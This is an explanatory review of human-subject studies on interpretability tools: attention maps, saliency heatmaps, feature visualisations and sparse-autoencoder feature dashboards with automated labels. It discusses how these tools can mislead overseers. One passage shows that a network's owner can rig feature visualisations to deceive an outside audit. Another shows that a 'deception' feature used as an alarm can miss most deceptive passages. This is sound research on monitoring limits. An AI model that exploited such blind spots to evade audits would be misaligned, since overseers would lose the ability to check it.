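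Dangal and Shakya tested attention by increasing it on articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. The average attention on these tokens rose by 16 to 24%. Two models predicted no better or worse than before, a third may have become slightly worse, and in a fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Yet in that fourth model, replacing prepositions usually harmed predictions more than replacing the same number of other words. Its predictions therefore depended on the prepositions, but apparently not on the average amount of attention on them.

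Dangal and Shakya used small models, confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances, and changed all the heads at once. Particular heads can still be essential, such as those that continue the sequence A B C A B with C, so an attention map of a head whose function is already known may be more informative than an average over all heads.

For other heatmaps, researchers usually estimate faithfulness by deleting the most strongly coloured parts first and checking how quickly the prediction changes. If they built the data themselves and know which part matters, they can measure how much of that part the heatmap covers. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that these two kinds of test can disagree about the same heatmap.

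### How people read coloured words

Even if a heatmap colours every word correctly, people may misjudge how important each word was to the model. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews. They told the crowdworkers that a model had classified each sentence as positive or negative, and that redder words had influenced the result more. After each sentence, the crowdworkers rated how important one of its words had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

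The colours were in fact random. This allowed Schuff and colleagues to separate the effect of a word's colour from the effects of everything else about it, since a long word was as likely to be pale as a short one. If people had read the heatmap as intended, only the colour would have affected their ratings. The colour did have by far the largest effect, but five other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger patch of colour behind it, which may explain the rise.
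- Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings. People seem partly to have answered a different question, namely which words they would have relied on themselves.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- A word's rank among the colours in its sentence affected its rating separately from the colour itself, so people were comparing words with their neighbours instead of using a fixed scale.
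- Ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences.

Participants' comments are consistent with this. One person rated a clearly coloured full stop only 3 out of 7 because they could not see why it would be important.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a model that supposedly checked facts. Word length, sentence length and the drift over time mattered again. So did capital letters, the word's position and its grammatical role, which had made no clear difference in English. Word length also had an effect in a third study, with 60 participants and real scores from integrated gradients.

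The third study compared the ordinary heatmap with two alternatives. One showed a bar for each word in a separate area with a fixed bottom and top. All the bars had the same width, so long words no longer had more ink than short ones, and the effect of word length disappeared. The other corrected the heatmap's colours. Schuff and colleagues used the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the former paler and the latter darker. This removed the drift over time but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

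Neither alternative fixed most of the other problems. People still judged words relative to one another, even when the bars had a fixed scale. Bars are better when the reader has to compare amounts, but for only one known reason. The study measured how people read the display, not whether bars would also help them predict the model's behavior.

A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on Wikipedia sentences with 100 people, and again found effects of word length, capital letters and time. They also found that, with random colours, a strongly coloured "New" in a phrase such as "New York" tended to make "York" seem more important. When the two words didn't form a phrase, a strongly coloured neighbour made the rated word seem less important by contrast.

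With real scores, both effects appeared again but from different sides, and within a phrase the colour of the word on the right now had the effect. The pattern seems to depend on how the scores are distributed, so it is hard to correct in advance. Jacovi and colleagues question whether designers should colour single words at all. If designers coloured whole phrases, readers would at least not have to divide "New York" into two separate influences.

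### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An overseer with a model's answer and a heatmap often wants to know whether to accept the answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested whether visual explanations help with this decision, in 19 small studies with 950 people in total. Two of the four methods tested produced heatmaps of photographs. GradCAM works on an ordinary network and uses gradients to highlight the regions that contributed to a given class. BagNet, a network designed to be easier to interpret, adds up the evidence for each class from small patches of the photograph and chooses the class with the highest total.

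People who saw a single prediction with its heatmap tended to believe it, even when it was wrong. With GradCAM heatmaps on photographs of birds, they thought the model was right in 72% of the cases where it was right and in 67% of the cases where it was wrong, so the heatmaps gave them almost no help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

In the main task, people saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own heatmap, and had to choose the correct one. This made the task harder to pass by simply agreeing. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that people could not use their own knowledge. Guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

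| Heatmap and photographs | Correct choices when the model was right | Correct choices when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| GradCAM, many kinds of object | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, many kinds of object | 38.4% | 26.0% |

These eight figures average 40%, but the difference between the columns matters more. When the model was right, the heatmap for the correct answer was often distinctive enough for people to pick out, but when the model was wrong, they did little better than guessing. Overseers most need help when the model is wrong, and they don't know beforehand whether it is.

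Part of the difficulty was reading the heatmaps. Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four answers the model had predicted. With BagNet, this only required finding the reddest heatmap, because of how the network adds up its evidence. On birds, people identified the model's answer 50% of the time when the model was right and 30% when it was wrong, evidently because the four heatmaps looked too similar. Even so, people in these studies valued explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a model without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, and they required the largest gains for risky uses such as self-driving cars.

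No group went without heatmaps, because people with neither heatmaps nor class names would have had no basis for their judgments. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) does include such a group, for text. In that study, 136 people judged whether a language model had correctly answered questions about short passages. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could read the passage. Those who saw no highlighting judged 79% of the answers correctly, compared with 81% for those who saw heatmaps made with integrated gradients and 73% for those who saw heatmaps from a newer gradient-based method. Those who saw highlights made by other people scored 72%, as did those who saw only the answer marked in the passage.

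None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit or harm. People rated the human highlights clearly more helpful than either kind of machine heatmap, though they judged no more answers correctly with them. Across the experiment, people who trusted the model more tended to do worse. Half the answers were wrong, so being suspicious helped, and the link could be weaker with a more accurate model. Pafla and colleagues recommend that designers stop calling heatmaps explanations and offer them as a way to navigate a long text.

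Later results are also inconclusive. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts working with a model that named the concepts it had used were right 75% of the time, and 81.7% of the time when they also had saliency maps. If the maps had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) measured opinions instead of accuracy, asking 65 graduate students to rate whether heatmaps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the model's classification. Such ratings can show which heatmaps people like, but not whether the heatmaps help them catch errors.

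### When it helps to know where the model looked

Heatmaps do help with some tasks. In an experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), people studied photographs along with a model's predictions and heatmaps. They then had to predict the model's output for new photographs without heatmaps, so they could succeed only if they had learned something general about the model.

Heatmaps improved people's predictions in two tasks. In one, the model had to tell huskies from wolves, and it relied on the background instead of the animal. In the other, it classified leaves. Heatmaps did not help when the model had to distinguish two kinds of fox in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

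The researchers suggest that the results differed because knowing which part of the image the model used was enough in some tasks but not in others. If the colours fall on the snow around a wolf, people can see that the model is using snow and look for it in the next photograph. If the colours fall on a fox's face, the model might be using the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or the length of the muzzle, and people have to guess which. This hypothesis fits the three tasks, but the researchers formed it after seeing the results, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

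An experiment by Baer and colleagues shows that much can go wrong even when the answer is visible at the place a heatmap marks. They drew wiggly random curves and added a peak to some and a valley to others. The peaks and valleys looked much like the random wiggles, so people needed the heatmap to know which part of the curve mattered. They then had to notice whether that part went up or down. The researchers told people that an AI sorted the curves into two classes, but there was no real model, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct heatmap would look like.

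The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. One group had heatmaps that marked exactly the right place. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the coloured region sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the right place. Average accuracy was 69% with the exact heatmaps and 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% with the shifted ones. Guessing would give 50%, so participants whose heatmaps covered 70% of the right place did little better than guessing. The difference in accuracy between the exact and 85% groups could have been due to chance, but the difference between the 85% and 70% groups probably was not.

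Individual results varied more than the averages show. With perfect heatmaps, some people predicted almost every curve, while others did no better than guessing. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 people in this group described it correctly. Others named something else, such as the overall trend of the curve, and a few described only the coloured areas. Some people predicted well but still gave the wrong rule. An overseer could therefore learn from a completely faithful heatmap which region mattered and still be wrong about how the model used it.

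Heatmaps may work better on documents, because a reader can check the marked text. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tests a system that highlights the parts of a page relevant to a question and then the place where it found its answer. People using these highlights reliably told correct answers from incorrect ones, and could often work out the correct answer from the highlighted regions alone. They also said they would double-check an answer even when the evidence looked strong. The system's own developers ran this test. Pafla and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from marking the answer in a passage of under 200 words, where people could find the relevant sentence themselves and a highlight could save them little work.

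## Do images of what a neuron responds to help people predict its behaviour?

A heatmap describes a model's response to one input, but predicting how a unit will respond to new images requires knowing what it responds to in general. A feature visualisation is meant to show this in a single synthetic image. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tested such images in experiments with more than 2,000 people. The experiments used photo classifiers that are now old, but the results are still relevant to how much people can learn from feature visualisations.

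### From noise to an image

The algorithm starts with random noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation for every pixel. The simplest heatmaps display such a gradient as colours, but here the algorithm uses it to change the image. If x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η is a small step size, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for each step as:

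x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Suppose a unit receives only two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its activation is the left pixel's brightness minus the right pixel's, or zero if the result is negative. If the noise sets the pixels to 0.5 and 0.4 and the step size is 0.1, the first step changes them to 0.6 and 0.3. After five steps they reach their limits of 1 and 0. The finished image is white on the left and black on the right, so a person can guess that the unit detects edges of this kind.

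On a real network, this simple method gives poor results. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that popularised the technique, describes the resulting image as "a kind of neural network optical illusion", full of fine noise that activates the unit strongly but doesn't occur in real life. Researchers therefore add constraints, called regularisation, to make the image look more natural.

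One constraint penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. This removes much of the noise but also weakens real edges. Another shifts, rotates and resizes the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after small changes. Researchers can also restrict the search to images from a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. This gives the most lifelike results, but it may be unclear which details come from the model under study and which from the second network.

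A single image can also mislead by showing only part of what a unit responds to. In one of Olah and colleagues' examples, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then used the algorithm to generate several images at once, with an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, although one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

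Searching a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most would be simpler than making synthetic images. Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images can reveal more, because making them "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". For instance, photographs of dogs' eyes usually include the rest of the face, so they wouldn't show whether a unit responds only to the eyes. If it does, a synthetic image could show eyes alone. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) adds that researchers can make synthetic images without access to the model's training data.

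### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method help people predict what a unit will do. The units came from GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more. This is a form of forward simulation, and guessing would be correct half the time.

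In the main laboratory experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and more often very confident. With no reference images, they did little better than guessing.

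A second experiment with 23 people compared ways of presenting the images. When people saw only one strongly activating image, their accuracy was about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. When they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs, so extra photographs helped more than extra synthetic images. People who already knew about this kind of network did no better than the others. Accuracy also didn't clearly differ between units that researchers chose at random and units they picked because they looked easy to interpret.

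Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking one of the two photographs from those that activated the unit most and the other from those that activated it least. The results are therefore close to the best that people could do with these images, and are weaker evidence of how well people would predict a unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

### Covering part of a photograph

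If synthetic images isolate causes, their advantage should appear when people have to identify which part of a photograph activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with a simple kind of counterfactual simulation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

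The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five groups. One group saw nine synthetic images and another saw nine photographs. A third saw five photographs and four synthetic images, and a fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the part that activated the unit most. The last group saw no reference images.

People with synthetic images were right 67 or 68% of the time (the paper gives both figures). The other groups with reference images scored 66 or 67%, and the group without any scored 60%. Only the difference between having reference images and having none was statistically significant. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

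People could do better than chance without knowing anything about the unit, because it often responds most strongly to the main object in the photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered would be right about 63% of the time, and that always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area, such as blue sky, would do equally well. Accuracy with the reference images was about 7 percentage points higher than without them, but only about 4 points higher than these rules would achieve.

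In the same paper, they repeated the earlier choice between two photographs with 260 people online, and photographs again did better than synthetic images.

| Experiment | Photographs | Synthetic images | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs, 10 people | 92% | 82% | close to 50% |
| Two different photographs, 23 people | 91% | 72% | not tested |
| Two different photographs, 260 people online | 84% | 65% | not tested |
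| Two covered copies of one photograph, 50 people per group | 66–67% | 67–68% | 60% |

The same kind of image did better in each of the first three rows, but the benefit of synthetic images varied. Participants who saw them scored 32 points above chance in the first row and only 15 in the third. The experiments differed in their participants and in the units they tested, so the 82% from the first laboratory study is probably a high estimate.

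### Larger models and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet might simply have been hard to understand. A larger network could give more concepts their own unit, and one trained on more data might respond to things that people find more natural. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine networks, the largest of which had 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

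People did no better with any of the newer networks than with GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, they chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network, although the networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all nine networks. They helped more for a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input than for the ordinary version of the same network, but still far less than photographs did.

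The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images, but the photographs people chose between no longer came from the very ends of the activation range. In the mildest version, the more activating photograph still activated the unit more than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

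This matters for overseers because few inputs activate a unit as strongly as the displayed examples. Participants had learned enough to recognise the most extreme cases, but not enough to rank photographs that were only a little less extreme. Units that were easy to predict in the first version did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones, so an overseer can't assume that a unit with clear examples is well understood.

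### Why photographs do as well or better

A person choosing between two different photographs can succeed without knowing what causes the activation. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, but all the reference photographs show whole faces. Someone who wrongly concludes that the unit detects faces will still choose a photograph of a dog over one of a car. Features that usually appear with the cause help people choose correctly, and photographs show more of these features than synthetic images do. People are also used to looking at photographs. Several of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the synthetic images were exhausting to understand.

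One could object that the test favours photographs unfairly because it also uses photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for this purpose, but synthetic images might still be better for predicting a response to something unusual.

When the two choices are copies of the same photograph, knowing that the unit responds to dogs doesn't help, because the dog is in both. The person has to know whether the eyes matter more than the ears. In this task, photographs lose their advantage over synthetic images, as one would expect if part of it came from features that merely accompany the cause. But synthetic images don't help more than photographs either. If synthetic images do isolate causes, people couldn't use that information any better than what they got from photographs.

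The two tasks also leave different amounts of room for improvement, since people without references score about 50% in one and 60% in the other. In the occlusion task, each square had sides 40% as long as the image's, so it covered 16% of the picture, and the two squares could overlap. They sometimes had similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do better when the effects differed more. An increase of 7 points may therefore understate what people had learned about some units.

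The other task has the opposite problem. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated it for two of the networks, keeping the weakly activating references but replacing the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the range, which carry little information about the unit. People still did better than guessing, choosing correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for the other. They could rule out an answer from what the unit did not respond to. If the weakly activating images include a lot of corn, for example, a new photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice.

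The new baseline changes how the two networks compare. In the 2023 results, people were right 83% of the time for the first network and 80% for the second, so the first seemed easier to understand. But the first network's score is 23 points above its new baseline, while the second's is about 26 points above. The control weakens comparisons between networks more than it weakens the case for photographs, which also beat synthetic images when Borowski and colleagues left out the weakly activating references.

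### Does a synthetic image take the same route through the network?

A synthetic image can activate the same unit as a photograph while producing different activations in earlier layers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked for this using the units in GoogLeNet's last layer, each of which stands for a known class such as "cat". They ran photographs and synthetic images of each class through the network and compared the activations in the earlier layers. A score of 1 means that the activations for a synthetic cat are as similar to those for photographs of cats as those are to one another, and a score of 0 means that they are no more similar than the activations for photographs of other things.

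The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference would be acceptable in the earliest layers, which respond to simple things like colours and lines, because a drawing of a cat can differ from a photograph in both. But the middle layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, and a good synthetic cat should have some of the same parts as a real one.

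Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, though they tested only one method and the final units of one network. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding that people learn something from the images, because an image can give a useful hint about what activates a unit even if the network processes that image differently from natural ones. The result is a bigger problem for researchers who want to use the images to work out how the network gets from pixels to an answer.

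They also showed that someone who controls a network can make its feature visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, so the visualisations are unreliable for an outside audit.

### What the strongest response leaves open

People can learn little about a unit's other responses from even a perfect image of what activates it most. The two-pixel unit described earlier has an activation of 0.8 when the left pixel is brighter than the right by 0.8. A second unit could stay at zero until the difference exceeds 0.9 and then rise steeply, reaching 1 when the difference is 1. Both units respond most to the same image, white on the left and black on the right, and both reach the same maximum. No one could tell them apart from that image, even though at a difference of 0.8 the first is close to its maximum and the second is inactive.

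Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. They considered a person who knows which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly, but knows nothing else about the unit beyond some broad assumption. If the activation can range from 0 to 10, always guessing 5 will never be wrong by more than 5. They showed that no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error for every neural network, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

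The result still holds if the person knows more about the network, for example that making any pixel brighter can never lower the activation, or that the network is made of straight-line pieces. Exact prediction is possible only in trivial cases, such as when a unit's activation never changes or is a straight-line function of a single number.

These are worst-case results, and training doesn't produce arbitrary units. People in the experiments predicted activations better than chance, partly because they have reasonable expectations about which photographs resemble one another. But the proof fits the harder version of the 2023 experiment, where synthetic images of the strongest response gave people almost no help in predicting responses to slightly less extreme photographs. Photographs from several levels of activation would give people information that neither kind of extreme image contains.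 Olah and colleagues had already mentioned this as an advantage of searching a dataset.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm those ideas, and always showing the visualisations alongside other evidence, such as photographs. This is close to what Olah and colleagues did with the fur unit. Olah and colleagues had also written that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

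### Better images and combined displays

One reply to these results is that the experiments tested an old way of making the images. MACO, a method from 2023, treats an image as a sum of waves. It keeps the strength of each wave at the level found in a typical photograph and adjusts only how the waves line up. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moves further away from maximising the activation. Its algorithm collects about 50 real images or image patches that represent what the unit responds to, and records the activations they produce in several layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until the activations of the synthetic image have a similar distribution. This discourages patterns that repeat all over the image, because they produce too many high activations. For units inside the network, the algorithm also gives more weight to activations that matter to the unit, so that background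 such as the grass behind an animal is less likely to appear.

ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's and 21% of those made with the approach that Olah and colleagues had used. In a separate test, 58 people rated VITAL's images as better matches for a word or a set of photographs, and described the intended class more accurately from the image alone. Görgün and colleagues report that VITAL also did best in a choice task that followed the protocol of the 2021 occlusion study.

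This is good evidence that people can recognise more in the new images. But the three tasks in the main study compared synthetic methods only with one another, so they don't show whether VITAL would help people predict activations better than photographs do. VITAL also models its images on photographs, and Olah and colleagues pointed out that the more closely a method ties its images to real data, the more likely the images are to include things that merely appear alongside whatever activates the neuron. VITAL's weighting is meant to prevent this, and asking people to predict how changes to a photograph would affect the neuron's activation would test it directly.

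Another reply is that people can be shown both kinds of image. The mixed group in the 2021 experiment saw both and did no better than the groups that saw only one, although the task made it hard for any display to outperform the others. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues combined three displays: a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph. They also used SAE features instead of single units, hoping that each feature would represent one concept.

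Participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, so they could not succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click, the median scores for six vision models ranged from 71 to 86. People could therefore find many of the features. They did better with models whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. All four general-purpose models were harder for them than an older type of model of the same size, trained on labelled photographs. Being better at visual tasks did not make a model's features easier to understand, which agrees with the 2023 result.

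The study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed, because everyone saw all three displays. The location treated as correct was also an estimate, produced by a heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different method, all the scores fell, but the broad order of the models stayed the same.

They also asked people to describe features in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was highest for the model DINOv2, at 3.68. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking in the right place, and people's descriptions of its features agreed with one another the least. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to which model's features people understood.

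All these experiments tested whether people can tell what activates a unit or feature, not whether they can predict how the model's output would change if someone switched it off. A feature's images, like the texts that most activate a language-model feature, can be coherent without showing what that change would be. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point for vision models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats an interpretation as a hypothesis to test with controlled experiments. For instance, if a feature's images all show wings, a researcher can weaken the feature and check whether the model becomes worse at recognising birds.

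## What does a feature dashboard reveal, and what does it hide?

The example texts on a feature dashboard serve the same purpose for language models as the reference photographs did for vision models, and the other panels add further evidence. The best-known dashboards are on Neuronpedia, a public website that covers many open models. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes its pages as showing labels and their scores next to activating texts. An SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so researchers can read only a small share of the pages and have to rely on labels for the rest.

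The format comes from an interface that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on a very small language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and focused on one SAE with 4,096 features. One of these features, which responds to Arabic script, is a good example of what each panel contributes.

### What each panel answers

The label is a short description, usually written by a language model, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". It lets people search for a feature and suggests what the feature might represent. The label is only a hypothesis, which people can check against the evidence in the other panels.

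The top-activating texts show what is present when the feature is most active. Each token has a coloured background, and a stronger colour means a higher activation. For the Arabic feature, these texts are in Arabic script.

Samples from lower activation ranges show whether the label still fits when the feature is less active. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic script feature was active. The share was 98% where the activation was above 5 and 25% where the feature was barely active. That 25% is almost 200 times the share expected by chance, but three in four of the weakest activations were still on something else, which the top texts alone would not show.

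The histogram shows how often the feature is active and how strongly. Readers can use it to spot a bad label without reading any texts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature labelled as being about discussions of climate change. It was active on almost 97% of tokens, hardly any of which can have been about the climate.

The promoted and suppressed output words show how the feature directly affects the model's next word. If d is the feature's direction and W is the table of weights that turns activations into a score for every possible next token, the panel lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values of d·W. For the Arabic feature, the highest values belonged to pieces of Arabic characters. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on these effects, so agreement between the output words and the activating texts is evidence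 for a label. In a one-layer model, d·W is close to the feature's whole effect on the output. In a model with more layers, the panel shows only the direct effect, which later layers can change.

For some features, the list of words they promote is the only informative panel. In 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, described a feature that was active on a mix of function words and punctuation marks. Nothing connected the activating texts, but the feature promoted "she", "her" and "herself".

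Steering results show what happens when a researcher changes the feature's activation while the model is running. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value to see whether the model would abandon the sequence. In tests like this, the model's text matched their interpretation of the feature.

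### What the first ratings measured

Bricken and colleagues had chosen the Arabic feature because a computer can easily recognise Arabic script. To find out whether typical features were as clear, one of them rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The researchers divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals, and he separately scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. They looked beyond the top texts because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to have a single meaning at their highest activations. The score depended on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the texts and the output words.

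The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the explanations better than those with weaker ones.

The difference between 12 and 0 is large, and sampling the whole range was a sensible precaution. But the only rater was also an author. The score also measures whether an explanation fits the evidence on the page, which is easier than predicting the feature's response to new text. Claude, a language model, was given tests of that kind, using written explanations of the features. When asked whether a feature or neuron promoted a given output word, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing.

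### The passages that never reach the page

All the example texts on a dashboard activated the feature, so they can show what it responds to but not what it misses.

In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 passages, 1,000 are about deception. A feature is active on 300 of the passages, and 270 of those are about deception.

| | About deception | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 270 | 30 | 300 |
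| Feature inactive | 730 | 98,970 | 99,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The feature's precision is the share of its activations that are correct, 270 / 300 = 90%. Its sensitivity is the share of deceptive passages it detects, 270 / 1,000 = 27%. The top twenty examples come from the 300 passages in the first row. Since mistakes tend to be among the weaker activations, all twenty may well be about deception, in which case the dashboard will look perfect. Showing two hundred examples wouldn't reveal the low sensitivity, because the 730 missed passages are in the other row.

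This matters most to an overseer who wants to use the feature as an alarm. If the feature is active on a passage, the probability that the passage is about deception rises from 1% to 90%, so the passage is worth investigating. If the feature is inactive, the probability falls only to 730 / 99,700, or 0.73%, which is almost no evidence that the passage isn't about deception.

SAE training can produce such gaps because it penalises activity. Suppose one feature stands for mathematics and another for algebra. On a passage about algebra, the SAE can reduce activity by using only the algebra feature, which may already include what the two have in common. The mathematics feature then stays inactive on algebra. Researchers call this feature absorption. The Arabic feature had a similar gap. It was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", and a different Arabic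 feature was active in exactly those places. Someone reading only the first feature's dashboard could not have known that the SAE had captured the prefix with another feature.

### How language models write and grade labels

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models. One model, the explainer, reads texts with the activating tokens marked and writes a description of the feature. A second, the scorer, uses only that description to predict when the feature will be active. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features this way would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

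There are several ways to test a label:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature will be on every token.
- In detection, it reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether these are the tokens that activated the feature.
- In generation, a model writes new passages from the label, and the researcher checks whether they activate the feature.

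A feature's label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Labels that an explainer wrote from only the examples that activate the feature most strongly tended to be too narrow, and they scored worse than labels based on examples from the whole activation range. A dashboard that shows only these top examples could mislead people in the same way.

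Label scores, like the example texts, don't show how much deception the feature misses. Suppose a scorer that always recognises deception has to classify 50 passages that activate the deception feature and 50 random ones that don't. Among the activating passages, 90% are about deception, so it gets 45 right. Fewer than one in a hundred of the others are about deception, so it gets more than 49 of those right on average. The label scores about 95%, even though the feature misses 73% of the deceptive passages.

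EleutherAI acknowledges that random passages are weak counterexamples. In a harder test, a model writes passages to fit a label, and for a significant fraction of labels, these passages did not activate the feature. It is hard to tell whether such a failure means that the label was wrong, the passages were unsuitable, or the feature does not activate on some text that fits the label.

### Measuring what features miss

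In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided part of this problem by leaving out the label. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They then measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

The test covered 2,061 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about a million features, trained on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but some features with excellent labels had serious gaps. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to no more than a fifth.

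The language model might have written poor imitations, so people checked them. They saw several texts that activated a feature and one more text, without knowing where it came from, and rated how well it matched the others. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their features, people rated 79% as indistinguishable from the activating texts, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The raters included at least one author, and there were only 102 texts, but the result is clear enough to show that the failures usually came from the features, not the imitations.

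Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000. Researchers often prefer larger SAEs because they reconstruct the model's activations more accurately and their features are easier to interpret. An SAE can apparently improve on both measures while its individual features become less reliable detectors.

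The real gaps could be wider than these figures. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. Their test also covers only texts that closely resemble the known examples. If a deception feature's examples are all about cheating at cards, the new texts will be too, so the feature could get a perfect score and still miss every case of financial fraud.

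### Patterns in random directions

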